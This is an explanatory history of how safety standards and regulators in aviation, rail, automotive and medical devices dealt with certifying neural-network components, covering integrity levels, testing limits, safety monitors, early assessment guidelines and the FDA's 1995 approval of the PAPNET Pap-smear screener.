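# How safety certification came to accept machine-learned components

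## How safety-critical software is certified and why neural networks did not fit

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a product meets set safety requirements. Makers of aircraft, cars, trains, industrial machinery and medical devices generally have to show that their products are safe before anyone may use them, and a growing part of that evidence concerns software. For a long time, this software consisted of rules written by programmers, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The best-known kind of learned component is the neural network, and for decades the standards for safety-critical software offered no workable way to certify one. Between the early 1990s and 2026, regulators and standards committees moved at very different speeds towards accepting learned components under conditions, such as limits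 on what the component may control or where it may operate. This took so long because some of the methods certifiers used to judge ordinary software did not work on trained networks.

### Who sets the rules and who judges

Legislators and regulators set safety requirements, usually in general terms. Committees of engineers write standards that describe an accepted way to meet them. An authority or an accredited company then assesses the product.

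American airliners, for example, must meet section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules, which covers their systems. Any failure condition that would be catastrophic, which normally means several deaths and the loss of the aeroplane, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular without legal force, explains how a manufacturer can show this. For software, the method comes from DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a joint standard published by the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s matching guidance, *AMC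 20-115D* (2017), also allows an applicant to propose another method, provided it gives equivalent software safety and the agency approves it for that product. The process ends with type approval, the authority's certification of a design before anyone may sell or use a unit.

This arrangement does not forbid neural networks, but an applicant whose software does not fit DO-178C cannot use the accepted route to certification. The applicant must devise another way to show that the software is safe and persuade the authority to accept it for each product.

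Factories and railways have a similar arrangement. The International Electrotechnical Commission published its general standard, IEC 61508, in 1997. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of a level crossing, where functional safety includes whether the barriers come down when a train approaches but not whether their paint contains lead. Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as English law demands. If an industry has its own version, that version takes precedence, as with EN 50128 for railway software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Testing and certification companies such as TÜV Rheinland and Intertek do much of the assessment.

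### Integrity levels

Standards grade functions by integrity level, the degree of rigour required, which rises with the harm a failure would cause. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest, and each has a band of tolerable failure rates. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the bands come in two versions, depending on how often a function must act. A household smoke alarm senses all the time but rarely has to sound, so its band limits the chance that it fails when called on. For a function that acts more than once a year, or continuously, the band limits dangerous failures per hour.

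| Level | Rarely used functions: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Frequently or continuously used functions: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which rise in strictness from A to D. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), where A is the strictest.

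Under FAA guidance, each catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour, or less. The figure goes back to rough estimates for Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, and arrived at 10⁻⁷ for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of that total. The FAA, which recounts this history in an appendix, has kept the values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It also warns that they are aids to engineering judgement, not targets for accident rates.

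A limit of one failure per billion flight hours is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### What testing can show

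For a valve or a relay, an engineer can estimate a failure rate from data on wear and the number of backups. Software does not wear out, but a fault can be in the program from the start and cause a failure whenever an input triggers it. These failures look random because the inputs vary. Engineers can therefore still test software statistically, by running it in realistic conditions and measuring how long it goes without failing.

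If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, a tester must run the program long enough that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without a failure. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t = −ln(0.05)/λ, or roughly 3/λ.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running non-stop | 1,000 copies |
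|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that an annex to IEC 61508 gives the same figure of 3 billion hours for SIL 4. They add that the count restarts at zero after any failure, and after any change to the software that the developer cannot justify as harmless to the data.

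Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After t hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the program will run for another t hours without one, so establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but the result then comes mostly from the belief. To arrive at a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, the observer must believe before the test that the median is roughly a million.

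The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years. They also considered fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, their model required removing 23 bugs, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Having separate teams write two versions of the program and comparing the outputs also helps less than one might hope, because different teams tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

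Researchers disagree about whether software reliability can be measured statistically. Daniels and Tudor think software failures are not random enough. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and failed the next day. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a meaningful number on reliability in at least some cases, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. This dispute matters a good deal for a target failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but hardly at all for 10⁻⁹, which would take too many hours of testing to demonstrate whichever side is right.

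### Judging the process instead

Certifiers look mainly at how the developer made the software. According to the FAA, engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but with a complex one they either cannot determine all its states or would need an impractical number of tests. For complex systems, the agency therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. It expects more of this work when a failure would have worse effects.

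Engineers usually draw the process as a V. The left side runs down from the safety requirements through the architecture and the design of each unit to the code at the bottom. The right side runs up through the tests, each of which is opposite the step it checks. Unit tests check the code against the unit design, integration tests against the architecture, and a final validation against the safety requirements.

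The level crossing shows this in miniature. Ladkin lists among its hazards that a train approaches and the barrier stays up, and that the barrier comes down before the warning lights and bells start. During design a further question arises: what happens if something severs the cable from the train sensor? Suppose the engineers settle on three requirements. The barrier must come down for a train, it must come down if the cable breaks, and it must wait until the warning has run for five seconds. The code can then be a single rule:

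> Lower the barrier if (train detected OR cable broken) AND warning has run for five seconds.

Traceability is the documented link from each safety requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. It is complete for this rule because every condition traces to a requirement and every requirement to a hazard. In a code review, a second engineer checks the rule against the requirements. If the programmer had typed AND instead of OR, the reviewer would see that the barrier would come down only when there was both a train and a broken cable.

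Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. A demanding form of it, used in aviation, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Train detected | Cable broken | Warning has run | Barrier |
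|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | comes down |
| 2 | no | no | yes | stays up |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | comes down |
| 4 | yes | no | no | stays up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the train, tests 2 and 3 only in the cable, and tests 1 and 4 only in the warning. Coverage can also reveal code that may serve no requirement, if that code has still not run once the tests cover every requirement.

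The integrity level determines how much of this a developer has to do. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) shows that the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C and above, but a fully independent parallel channel only at ASIL D. IEC 61508 lists 16 properties that safe software should have, including correctness, predictability and repeatability. According to Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, these properties are supposed to emerge from following the prescribed process as a whole, and more than 200 requirements contribute to them.

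This evidence is weaker than it looks, as the people involved knew. DO-178C warns, in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, against inferring a failure rate from the level a program has met. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and one started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which began an era of airliners that depend on digital electronics to fly. Yet Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software, in remarks reproduced in *design for validation*. Certifiers could, however, inspect every step of the product.

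### What a neural network is

Suppose the railway now wants to replace the track sensor with a camera. Nobody can write down a rule for what a train looks like in fog, at night or half hidden by a tree. A neural network offers a way to detect trains without one. It is a long formula that turns input numbers into an output. In this case, the inputs are the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for "train".

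Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula for a very small network:

F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Each unit i multiplies the inputs x by its own weights wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ, and passes the result through a fixed curve φ. The network's output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by another weight vᵢ. Larger networks stack many layers of units and may have millions of weights.

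An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. The developers collect pictures and label each one "train" or "no train". They start the network with arbitrary weights, run the pictures through it, and use a cost function to measure how far its answers are from the labels. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats this many times. Braband and Schäbe compare this to fitting a straight line through points on a graph. The comparison is useful for safety because a line can fit its points well and still be badly wrong where there are no points.

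### Where the fit failed

The left side of the V rests on the assumption that engineers can fully specify what each component should do. Salay and colleagues found that a training set does not meet this assumption. Ten thousand pictures of trains are necessarily incomplete examples of the required behaviour, and they are most likely to lack dangerous situations, which tend to be rare. More pictures help, but some tasks may have no full specification. Salay and colleagues give the example of recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to catch some errors. Salay and colleagues still see a place for learned components. If people can define a category only partly by rules and need examples for the rest, learning may be the only way to build the function, and the standard would have to relax its completeness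 requirement. Developers can at least specify what the data must contain and check that it does, an idea that European aviation regulators later built into a W-shaped version of the process.

At the bottom of the V, a reviewer can read the program that runs a neural network, but it only multiplies and adds, and the same program could run a network trained for a different task. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Structural coverage also fails. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) showed in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that achieving it is either trivial or impractical, depending on the curve φ. If the curve is smooth, the program has no branches, and one test achieves full MC/DC. If the curve has a kink, as in the widely used ReLU, every unit counts as a branch, and the number of combinations grows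 exponentially with the number of units.

Certifiers treat a fault in ordinary software as a mistake that somebody can find and remove. A trained network makes some errors even when nobody has made a mistake, and the developer can only estimate their rate from samples. SIL 1, the least strict integrity level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A camera network that judges one picture per second and is right 99.99 per cent of the time makes an error about every three hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a single misread picture need not be dangerous and the system can wait for several pictures in a row before acting. However, errors on successive pictures of the same foggy scene are unlikely to be independent. Braband and Schäbe propose treating the network's errors like random hardware failures and counting them towards the failure rate that the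 integrity level allows. This describes the problem in terms the standards already use, but somebody then has to show that the rate is low enough, which again raises the question of how much testing is needed.

The last difficulty is retraining. Training can produce quite different weights from the same data, or after a small change to the data. Cheng and colleagues saw this effect in a highway driving predictor. They trained networks of several sizes on the same data, then used a mathematical proof technique to find the fastest leftward movement each could suggest with another car alongside on the left. The maximum was under 0.5 metres per second for one network and above 2 for another. The proofs took between five seconds and nearly four hours. For the largest network, the method timed out before finding the maximum, but it did prove a limit of 3 metres per second. A developer who corrects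 one line of ordinary code can usually argue that the rest of the evidence still stands, but that argument is much harder to make after retraining.

These difficulties make each other worse. Certifiers had come to rely on evidence about the development process because testing could not show that software met the required failure rates. Using a neural network weakens that evidence, and testing can no more fill the gap now than it could in 1993.

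Some of the old methods also work for neural networks. Salay and colleagues concluded that a network fails in the same way as other software, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the usual analysis of a failure's consequences still applies. Black-box tests work as before, but some code-level techniques in ISO 26262, such as the rule against using a variable name twice, have no counterpart in a network.

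### Frozen components, adaptive components and the safety case

All this assumes that the component is frozen, meaning that it stops learning before it is put into use. The network on the level crossing is then the same one the assessor examined. An adaptive component keeps changing in use. It might, for example, adjust its weights each winter as snow alters the view. This could make it better at its job, but evidence about software holds only for the version that produced it, and every adjustment creates a new version. The certifier therefore has to find enough evidence for the current version, as with a frozen network, and also for versions that do not exist yet.

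One instrument in the older system, the safety case, was flexible enough to cover a component of either kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Ladkin's account of IEC 61508, developers use it to document their safety work and try to demonstrate that the work was sufficient. The argument need not follow a fixed list of techniques. For the camera at the crossing, developers might claim that the network misses very few trains in daylight and clear weather, and support this with test results. They might add that the old track sensor stays in place and lowers the barrier regardless of the camera's output, and that the railway posts a guard in fog. Safety then depends only partly on the network, and the assessor can ask whether each claim is true and whether the claims together are sufficient.

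This freedom makes assessment harder, because the assessor has to judge the argument on its merits and may have no precedent to compare it with. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that was still a draft in 2019, is based on the safety case. Braband and Schäbe, who work for a train manufacturer and a certification company, observed that it covers what developers should argue but not how. In 2020 they knew of no published, complete safety argument for any AI application.

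## Standards of the 1990s keep neural networks in an advisory role

IEC 61508, written in the 1990s, mentions artificial intelligence (AI) in a single line of its tables of software techniques. Later readers took that line as a general warning against AI, but it covered only a narrower use and did not forbid it. Neural networks stayed out of safety-critical control anyway, mainly because developers could not produce the evidence the rest of the standard required.

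### One line in a table

The annexes to part 3 of the standard, which covers software, grade development techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). A technique can be highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) or not recommended (NR), and a dash means there is no recommendation for or against it. In the draft by IEC (1997), the software architecture table gives "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" a dash at SIL 1 and NR at every higher level. The table below compares it with some other techniques. The grades for the programming language C come from part 7, which describes each technique.

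| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration (moving functions onto whatever hardware still works) | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Safety bag (an external monitor) | – | R | R | R |
| Modular design | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| C | R | – | NR | NR |
| C with a language subset, a coding standard and static analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |

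The final text of part 3 of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* came out in December 1998. A second edition replaced it in 2010 and kept the same grades for AI, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

A developer who wants to use a technique graded NR or leave out one graded HR should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. On paper, a SIL 2 system with AI fault correction therefore needed the same kind of justification as one without modular design.

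The grades for C show how a developer could overcome an NR. Plain C is not recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but C is highly recommended at all four levels if the developer uses a safer subset of the language, a coding standard and static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it. Engineers knew which features of C led to mistakes and had tools to find them. They had no list of error-prone features for AI, so a developer would have had to invent the restrictions and persuade the assessor that they were sufficient.

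Railways had their own tables of graded techniques, in a binding annex to EN 50128, *Railway applications* (2001). The European standards body CENELEC approved this early edition in November 2000. *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide from the software tools company AdaCore, explains that the railway scale adds a "mandatory" grade and that developers must again explain their choice if they use a technique graded NR (not recommended). The architecture table in today's railway standard, *Railway Applications – Requirements for software development*, includes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest integrity level, basic integrity.

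### A narrower clause than its readers thought

Milburn and Erskine (2019) considered handing train driving, railway signalling and maintenance scheduling to AI. They reported that IEC 61508 positively does not recommend AI above SIL 1. Analog Devices summarised the clause in the same way, and both summaries omit the clause's words "fault correction".

The Bureau of Indian Standards (2009) reprinted the 2000 text of part 7, which describes AI fault correction as a way to forecast and correct faults while a system is running. One advantage it lists is that engineers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This describes an expert system, a program that applies written rules, and one of the two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. A neural network has no such rules to check, and a network that looks for trains does not correct faults. The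 tables in part 3 do not name neural networks, but according to a note to one of them, developers should not assume that an unlisted technique is excluded.

The committee seems to have worried more about systems that improvise repairs than about learning. The AI entry in Part 7 refers readers to a warning, given for error-correcting codes, that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to correct it, because only some errors can be corrected properly. The committee gave dynamic reconfiguration, which also changes a running system after a fault, the same grades as AI.

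The broad reading is still plausible. If the committee would not recommend AI for correcting faults at SIL 2, it is unlikely to have accepted AI in the main control function. A network not covered by the AI entry also still had to satisfy the rest of part 3. Its weights most resemble what the IEC calls application data, such as the list of cuts for a computer-controlled machine tool, which a general program reads and carries out. Developers must verify that such data are complete and that the values are correct. An engineer can check a list of cuts against the drawing of the part. Nobody can say what the correct value of a particular weight is, however, so deleting the AI entry would have changed very little.

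Part 7 did describe one route that relied less on inspecting a component's insides. Developers could trust a software module that nobody had rigorously verified if it had a good enough service record. The module needed at least a year of use with an unchanged specification, a known pattern of demands and no safety-related failures. It needed 300 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 demands with 95 per cent confidence, and 690,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9 per cent confidence. (The formula is the same as for the testing times of ordinary software, with runs in place of hours.) A frozen network could in principle build such a record, but it would first need a job in which nobody's safety depended on it, and retraining would presumably restart the count. The committee thought a service record would be enough by itself only in rare cases.

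DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of the aviation software standard DO-178C, had no clause on neural networks, but it still kept them out. It called for traceability and structural coverage in critical software, and a trained network could not meaningfully provide either.

### The safety bag

Part 7 was more favorable to AI than the grades in part 3 suggest. According to part 7, AI could support supervision, maintenance and fault forecasting "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". A diverse channel is a second path from sensors to controls that engineers build differently from the first, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat both. However, a note refers readers back to the negative grades in part 3. Analog Devices found that the 2010 edition still included the sentence about AI support, and saw in it some hope that the guidance might change.

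The safety bag turned out to be the more useful idea. It is a monitor that runs on a separate computer, follows a different specification and watches the main computer continuously. It ensures only that the main computer acts safely, even if not correctly. If the main computer starts to enter a dangerous state, either it or the safety bag must return the system to a safe one. At the level crossing, a safety bag might enforce the rule that the barrier must be down whenever the old track sensor detects a train. If the camera network mistook a cloud for a train and kept the barrier down all afternoon, the safety bag would not intervene, because the error would delay drivers without breaking that rule.

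AI can be either the monitor or the component being monitored. Part 7's only reference for the safety bag is a 1980s conference paper, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, which suggests that some engineers first thought of AI as the monitor. But the monitor must itself reach the appropriate integrity level, and nobody could show that a neural network did. It makes more sense to let the network do the difficult work and have a simple conventional program monitor it. Engineers now usually call such a program a run-time monitor, meaning a simpler, conventionally certified part that overrides another component when that component leaves safe limits.

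This works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on and the monitor has a simple way to detect danger. The level crossing has both. An airliner in flight cannot simply stop to reach a safe state. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has no simple check, because it can find a missed pedestrian only by detecting pedestrians itself.

### First attempts at assessment

Researchers at the University of York were among the first to ask what certifying a network would take. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that there were no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and no unambiguous way to specify a network. People tend to use networks for problems that are hard to describe formally, which makes a specification difficult to write. Although a network is simple compared with ordinary software, proving that it meets a specification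 may still be hard, because engineers cannot easily divide it into useful parts and check each one, as they can with a complicated conventional design. Morgan and Austin concluded that existing verification methods would probably fail and that developers might need more complete testing. In 1996, with Bedford, they considered what a standard for certifying networks would have to contain.

A more practical attempt came from Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) gives guidelines that would let assessors of conventional software assess networks too. The guidelines covered only two common kinds of network, used to classify things or estimate quantities. These accounted for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control,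 which included most of the safety-critical work that interested Lloyd's Register.

Nabney and colleagues started from the premise that the program that trains and runs a network is small and does not depend on the application. Assessors can therefore certify it by existing methods, much as they might examine a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine code. Training is then like compilation, and the weights are like the machine code. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler starts from source code that a reviewer can read, while training starts from data. Nabney and colleagues accepted that any assessment of the weights had to be statistical. They thought this might be an advantage, since safety cases usually argue that the probability of failure is low enough.

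Under the guidelines, assessors were to check both that the developers had worked in a controlled way and that the network had passed its tests and met its specification, because neither check was sufficient alone. Since the data had in effect become part of the program, developers had to control them as strictly as any other project document. They also had to record the random numbers used to set the starting weights and divide the data, so that someone else could repeat the training.

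Nabney and colleagues also proposed that a safety-critical system in service should measure how novel each input is and flag outputs that are likely to be unreliable. A network is less reliable where it had few training examples. The network can also give error bars, a range of likely values around its answer. With a suitable statistical method, this range widens where training data were sparse.

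The team tried the guidelines on two real projects:

- **Questar**, from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, tracked sleep and wakefulness from recordings of brain activity. It needed ten seconds for a night that took a person about an hour to analyse by hand, and clinicians used it as a diagnostic aid. The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 samples. However, the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had never asked clinicians how costly different mistakes would be. The error bars did not hold up on new data. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness, and it had no monitor to catch them.
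- **An engine management system**, still at an early stage, used a network to set ignition timing and fuel injection. Conventional systems look these values up in tables and draw straight lines between the measured points. The assessors found no order of priority among the objectives and had difficulty tracing design features to requirements. The developers had also assumed a particular pattern of noise in the data without testing the assumption.

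From this, Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a well-developed and properly tested network about as effectively as conventional software. This was optimistic, because one of the two systems gave advice to doctors and the other was unfinished, so neither trial tested whether the method could support a high integrity level. Nabney and colleagues listed integrity levels and networks that control a machine directly as future work, and they knew of few if any useful tests for weaknesses in the data. The trials did show that an ordinary assessor's questions could uncover real faults in a neural network project, such as the missing monitor in Questar.

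### Four criteria for a safety case

By 2001, neural networks were used in enough safety-related work for Paulo Lisboa to review them for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. RSSB's *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, a British research project that finished in 2003, looked for possible applications. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) cite Lisboa's review for uses in medicine, industrial control and defence. They observe that networks in these fields had only advisory roles because nobody had argued convincingly that the networks were safe.

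Kurd and Kelly, also at York, set out what such an argument would have to show. Their safety case has one main claim, that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function, and four criteria that support it.

**Correct function** requires the network to compute the function its designers intended, or at least a part of that function for which they have found and controlled all the hazards. Kurd and Kelly distinguished two ways to argue this. The first is to work out what the network does by analysing its individual neurons and weights. The second is to vary the inputs and observe the outputs, which they judged would not be enough. But the first method did not work on ordinary networks, whose behaviour is spread over all the weights in a way people cannot understand. They hoped that networks built from smaller modules would be easier to analyse. In 2003, correct function was the criterion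 furthest from being met.

Learning is the main obstacle to predictable and repeatable behaviour. A network that keeps adapting can forget what it learned earlier, so a camera at a rail crossing that adjusts to snow all winter might no longer recognise trains in July. Developers could prevent this by freezing the network, but it would then no longer adapt.

**Tolerance of faulty inputs.** Kurd and Kelly counted any input outside the specified set as faulty. Under their criterion, the network should detect and suppress such inputs or stay safe despite them, for example with a gate that admits only data from a region the developers have validated. They treated the criterion as optional, depending on the application. Developers already had some of the means, including Aston's novelty checks, but defining the valid region was difficult. An engineer can state the valid range of an engine's speed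 and temperature, but it is much less clear how to state the valid range of photographs of a railway line.

The network must not produce a hazardous output for any input. Monitors and fixed limits could ensure this where the danger is visible in the output, such as a command for far too much fuel. They help much less with a train detector, because "no train" is an ordinary output that is dangerous only when a train is present.

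So in favourable applications, developers could make a reasonable case for the last three criteria by freezing the network and checking its inputs and outputs, but they could not do so for the first. Kurd and Kelly did not apply the criteria to a real system, and they warned that constraining a network enough to argue for its safety might remove the performance that made it worth using.

The York and Aston groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Kurd and Kelly objected that error bars and statistical validation still left the network a black box. For highly critical uses, they wanted arguments from analysis as well as from tests, in line with a British defence standard for conventional software. How practical testing is depends largely on the integrity level. With 1,000 copies on test, a developer might demonstrate the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 1 in under two weeks,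 if the test conditions matched real use. Demonstrating the highest rate allowed at SIL 3 would take more than three years, and the developer could not retrain the network during that time. The Aston approach could plausibly support a function with a low integrity level, but at higher levels the demand for analysis was hard to avoid, and no suitable analysis existed.

An advisory role avoided the problem by leaving the final decision to a person. Questar gave its scores to a clinician, and a network that American regulators approved in 1995 for reading Pap smears also left the diagnosis to people. In such a role, a network's mistake does harm only if the person relying on it fails to notice. This safeguard is weaker than it seems if the network is right so often that people stop checking.

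## Medical regulators approve a neural network on trial evidence, 1995 to 2018

PAPNET, a neural network for reading Pap smears, was made by Neuromedical Systems in New York State. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, approved it in 1995, mainly because of its accuracy in trials. The FDA then relied on the same kind of evidence to give image-reading software more authority, and by 2018 it had authorised a system that detects an eye disease without a doctor looking at the images.

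### A second look at negative smears

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. Laboratory staff examine it under a microscope for cancer and the changes that precede it. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. The Spokesman-Review reported in August 1995, in *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, that laboratories missed about 30 per cent of abnormal smears. American laboratories had to re-examine only 10 per cent of slides as a check, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

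*Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) describes how PAPNET worked. An automated microscope with a video camera scanned the slide, and a first program selected some of the images. The neural network ranked these and kept the 128 most suspicious. A person then looked at the 128 images on a monitor and re-examined the slide if anything seemed wrong. The network could cause a miss by leaving out the one image that mattered. But people had already judged the slide negative, so the patient was no worse off than without PAPNET, provided that the first reader had been as careful as before.

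Neuromedical applied for approval of PAPNET in September 1994. The FDA's advisory panel unanimously supported the application the following August, but stressed that doctors must use the device only to check existing diagnoses. The FDA approved it on 8 November 1995 with that restriction. According to the FDA's notice, *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), the device was for re-examining smears "previously reported as negative", in addition to the quality checks laboratories already had to carry out.

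The company had submitted data on 12,052 samples from ten laboratories, according to *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* in the trade publication The Gray Sheet. In one test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97 per cent, according to FDA figures in the Spokesman-Review. However, 43 per cent of these smears were abnormal, compared with about 6 per cent in the Sydney laboratory where Farnsworth and colleagues worked, so the people reviewing the images may have been unusually alert.

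Another study tested PAPNET on a task closer to its actual use. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (1997), Koss, Sherman and colleagues studied 228 women with biopsy-confirmed invasive cancer or high-grade precancerous lesions. They retrieved 487 earlier smears from these women that laboratories had judged negative. Using PAPNET, they found abnormalities in 98 of the smears, from 72 women (31.6 per cent of the women, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 38). Excluding abnormalities of debatable significance reduced the number of women to 44.

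Koss and colleagues also ran 9,666 other negative smears through PAPNET as controls and found lesions in 127. They estimated that PAPNET made quality-control rescreening 5.1 times as productive. They based this estimate on past records from several of the laboratories, so it does not show what equally attentive people would have found by rescreening the same slides.

In October 1996, after a study of over 16,000 patients, the FDA let Neuromedical advertise the stronger claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times more false negatives than people re-examining the same number of smears, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported.

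The gain in everyday work was smaller. Farnsworth and colleagues, who had no financial link to Neuromedical, ran 54,658 negative smears through PAPNET in 1995. They reclassified 266 as abnormal, which raised the laboratory's total of abnormal smears by 7 per cent, while the company claimed increases of up to 30 per cent. Most of the extra findings were low-grade, but 17 were high-grade, and biopsies confirmed 15 of those.

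### Accuracy or explanation

Less than three months after approving PAPNET, the FDA held a public workshop on computer-aided diagnosis. The agency had begun writing guidance for its reviewers and wanted advice on how to evaluate such devices.

The meeting summary from the FDA (1996) includes six criteria that Harvey Rudolph, an FDA official, suggested for judging how much a software failure could harm a patient:

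- the seriousness of the disease
- the time frame for using the information
- agreement with accepted medical practice
- the format and presentation of the data
- whether the recommendations concern an individual or patients in aggregate
- the clarity of the algorithm

Rudolph wanted to use the criteria in a policy on which medical software the FDA could exempt from its usual requirements. He classed computer-aided diagnosis as high-risk, so these devices would need review in any case. An obscure algorithm added to a device's risk but did not disqualify it. In aviation and industry, by contrast, a developer who could not trace the software's behaviour to requirements lacked the main evidence that certifiers accepted.

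Several people at the workshop wanted a device to show how it had reached its conclusion, so that a doctor could judge whether to trust the output of what would otherwise be a "black box". Others thought this was too simple, because a hard problem rarely has a short explanation. They argued that users needed to know how accurate and consistent the device was.

The FDA had already come close to the second view. Max Robinowitz, who worked in the division that handled laboratory devices, told the workshop that the agency had approved the two Pap smear readers based on their design and on test data, which had to show that each device was safe and effective for its intended use and intended patients. Test data suited a neural network because testers can count the abnormal smears it catches without knowing what a particular weight does. Such evidence was also familiar in medicine, since a trial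 can show that a drug works before anyone understands how.

A badly designed trial is a safety problem if approval rests on it. David Zahniser, from the device maker Cytyc, wanted disease to be as common in the trial as in routine work, because too many abnormal slides can change how vigilant people are. Taking part in a trial also makes people more careful, so he argued for comparing a group that used the device with one that did not. Other participants warned that developers often mixed their training pictures with their test pictures, which makes a network look better than it is, and that an algorithm might be very sensitive to the sensors that had produced its training data.

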